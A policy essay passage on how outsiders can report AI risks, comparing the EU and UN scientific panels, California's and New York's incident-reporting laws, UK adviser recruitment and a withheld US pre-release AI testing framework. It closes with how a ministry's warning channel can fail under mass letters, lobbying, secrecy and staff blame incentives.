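Several governments and the United Nations have set up bodies or reporting systems for AI risks, but they are mostly for specialists, companies and employees.

| Channel | Who can use it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the EU's scientific panel | The panel's 60 experts | The panel has existed since June, and it is unclear whether it has issued an alert |
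| California's incident reports | AI developers and members of the public | The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 |
| California's whistleblower protection | Employees of large AI companies | Unclear |
| New York's incident reports | Large AI developers | None, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The UN's scientific panel | Its 40 members write the reports | A preliminary report in July |

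The European panel has the most direct route to a regulator. It can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the text of the law on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. An outsider with good evidence would therefore have to persuade a member, who would then need the support of at least 30 others.

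The panel also started late. The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the year from August 2025, before it gained full investigative powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so for the first ten months there was no panel to send alerts.

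California's law, SB 53, is the most open to outsiders. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* webpage links to a form for both. Under the statute, as published by CounselStack, a report must include the date of the incident, a short description, and the reasons it qualifies as critical. The law also protects whistleblowers at large AI companies, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

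Outsiders can't see what others have reported, because public records requests don't cover the incident reports (CalMatters, 2025). State legislators and the governor can see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. The annual report to the legislature will be the first chance to learn whether the public has used the form.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That should give the state facts that outsiders rarely have, but it is unclear whether anyone other than these developers will be able to report.

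The UN panel is even less like a complaints office. The General Assembly approved its members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and will serve until February 2029, as Minkara explains. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, so it can't order anyone to fix a system. UN News also reports the panel's finding that AI companies carry out many safety assessments themselves and that independent evaluation needs to be stronger. A campaigner can quote that finding to a government.

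For most outsiders, that leaves California's form, which has no obvious place for many of their warnings. A philosopher who predicts loss of control in 2030 has no incident to report. A benefit claimant with a wrong bill would struggle to call the error critical, and Robodebt wouldn't have qualified because it used no AI model. These people can still go to an ombudsman, a legislator, a court or a journalist, as the Australian and Dutch claimants did, but that took years. A ministry could fill much of the gap with a general form that accepts forecasts as well as incidents.

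### Open recruitment of advisers in Britain

Governments can also bring outsiders in before a crisis. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called for open recruitment to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers, according to the summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The Inquiry wanted the Government Office for Science to keep a register of willing experts and update it regularly through open calls for applications.

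The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it already had a register and would improve its selection process that year. It described open calls as a "longer-term ambition" and worried about how many people might apply and the staff needed to assess them. The worry is reasonable, since a register with thousands of unsorted names would be little use in an emergency. But the government also mentioned an easier option, a targeted call for whatever expertise is missing. In early 2020, that could have been a call for people who understood how small particles move through air.

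Lack of pay could also keep outsiders away. The Inquiry wanted advisers paid when the work took them away from their jobs. The government promised guidance on compensating universities, other institutions and companies whose staff contribute a lot, but didn't mention people who work for themselves. A self-employed security tester might not be able to afford several weeks of unpaid work.

Open recruitment would help adjacent experts most. It would do little for a tenant or a benefit claimant, who usually has one important fact to report and doesn't want to join a committee.

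### The secret American testing framework

Outsiders can also do little about a safety test if they don't know what it covers. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release, but it hadn't published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the text to be released.

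Protect Democracy, a campaigning nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government had. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

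The refusal became public in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter, dated 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One record was the seven-page framework, and 28 were messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

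The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that some records contained confidential business information. Parts of this are plausible, since a list of the exact tests could help someone train a model to pass them. It is harder to see why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers, one of the questions Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. A biologist who suspects that the government isn't testing for a particular danger can't find out, and officials may never hear about the gap.

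### How a channel can fail

A ministry that opens its own channel will probably get more mail than it can read, because anyone can now have a chatbot write hundreds of different letters making the same point. If 10,000 letters arrive and each takes 20 minutes, one person would need about 90 weeks to read them all. Staff could instead use software to group the letters by claim. If there were 50 claims, one person could spend two hours on each and finish in less than three weeks. Staff shouldn't reject a letter because a machine wrote it, since the sender may have needed help with writing or with a second language.

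Grouping letters can cause staff to miss one that contains a new fact among thousands that don't. Staff can reduce that risk by also reading some letters at random. If 1% of the letters contain something new, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample at ten minutes per letter takes another 50 hours.

Lobbyists can also organise letters that look like spontaneous public concern. A trade association might pay for 500 small businesses to object to a safety rule, or a campaign group might give 500 supporters the same story. Senders should state on the form who wrote the text, who paid for it, and what they saw personally. These questions will put off some people with real evidence, so the office needs to let them stay anonymous and use only the information it can check. To avoid repeating the mistake over Markopolos's reward, staff also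 need to check claims from senders who have something to gain.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some of it is justified. A ministry can publish a list of warnings that briefly states what it did about each, and withhold the details of a security flaw until the supplier has fixed it. An outside reviewer with security clearance can read all the files that must stay secret and report how many the staff handled badly. These measures take lawyers' and reviewers' time, and companies may volunteer less information if they expect some of it to become public. Legal powers to demand records would partly make up for that.

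The last problem is the staff's own incentives. SEC managers put too much weight on the number of examinations finished. Junior examiners who wanted to continue were told that time was up, and they got little support when Madoff became aggressive. Kotz found no evidence that anyone's connections to Madoff had influenced the SEC's work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being true. If the official asks for a test and it finds nothing, they get 1 unit of blame. If they stay silent about a real hazard, they get 10 units, but only one time in 20, because there is usually no record of who decided. Their expected blame is 0.9 for asking for a test and 0.05 for staying silent. If the log always names the person who closed the file, the expected blame for silence rises to 1, and asking for a test becomes slightly safer for the official.

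Fear of blame can also lead staff to send every letter to the minister. Managers can discourage this by judging staff on the reasons and probabilities they recorded over many files, rather than on one bad outcome. That takes a year or two of records and a manager willing to defend someone who gave a warning a 5% chance of being right and closed the file properly, even if the warning later proved correct.
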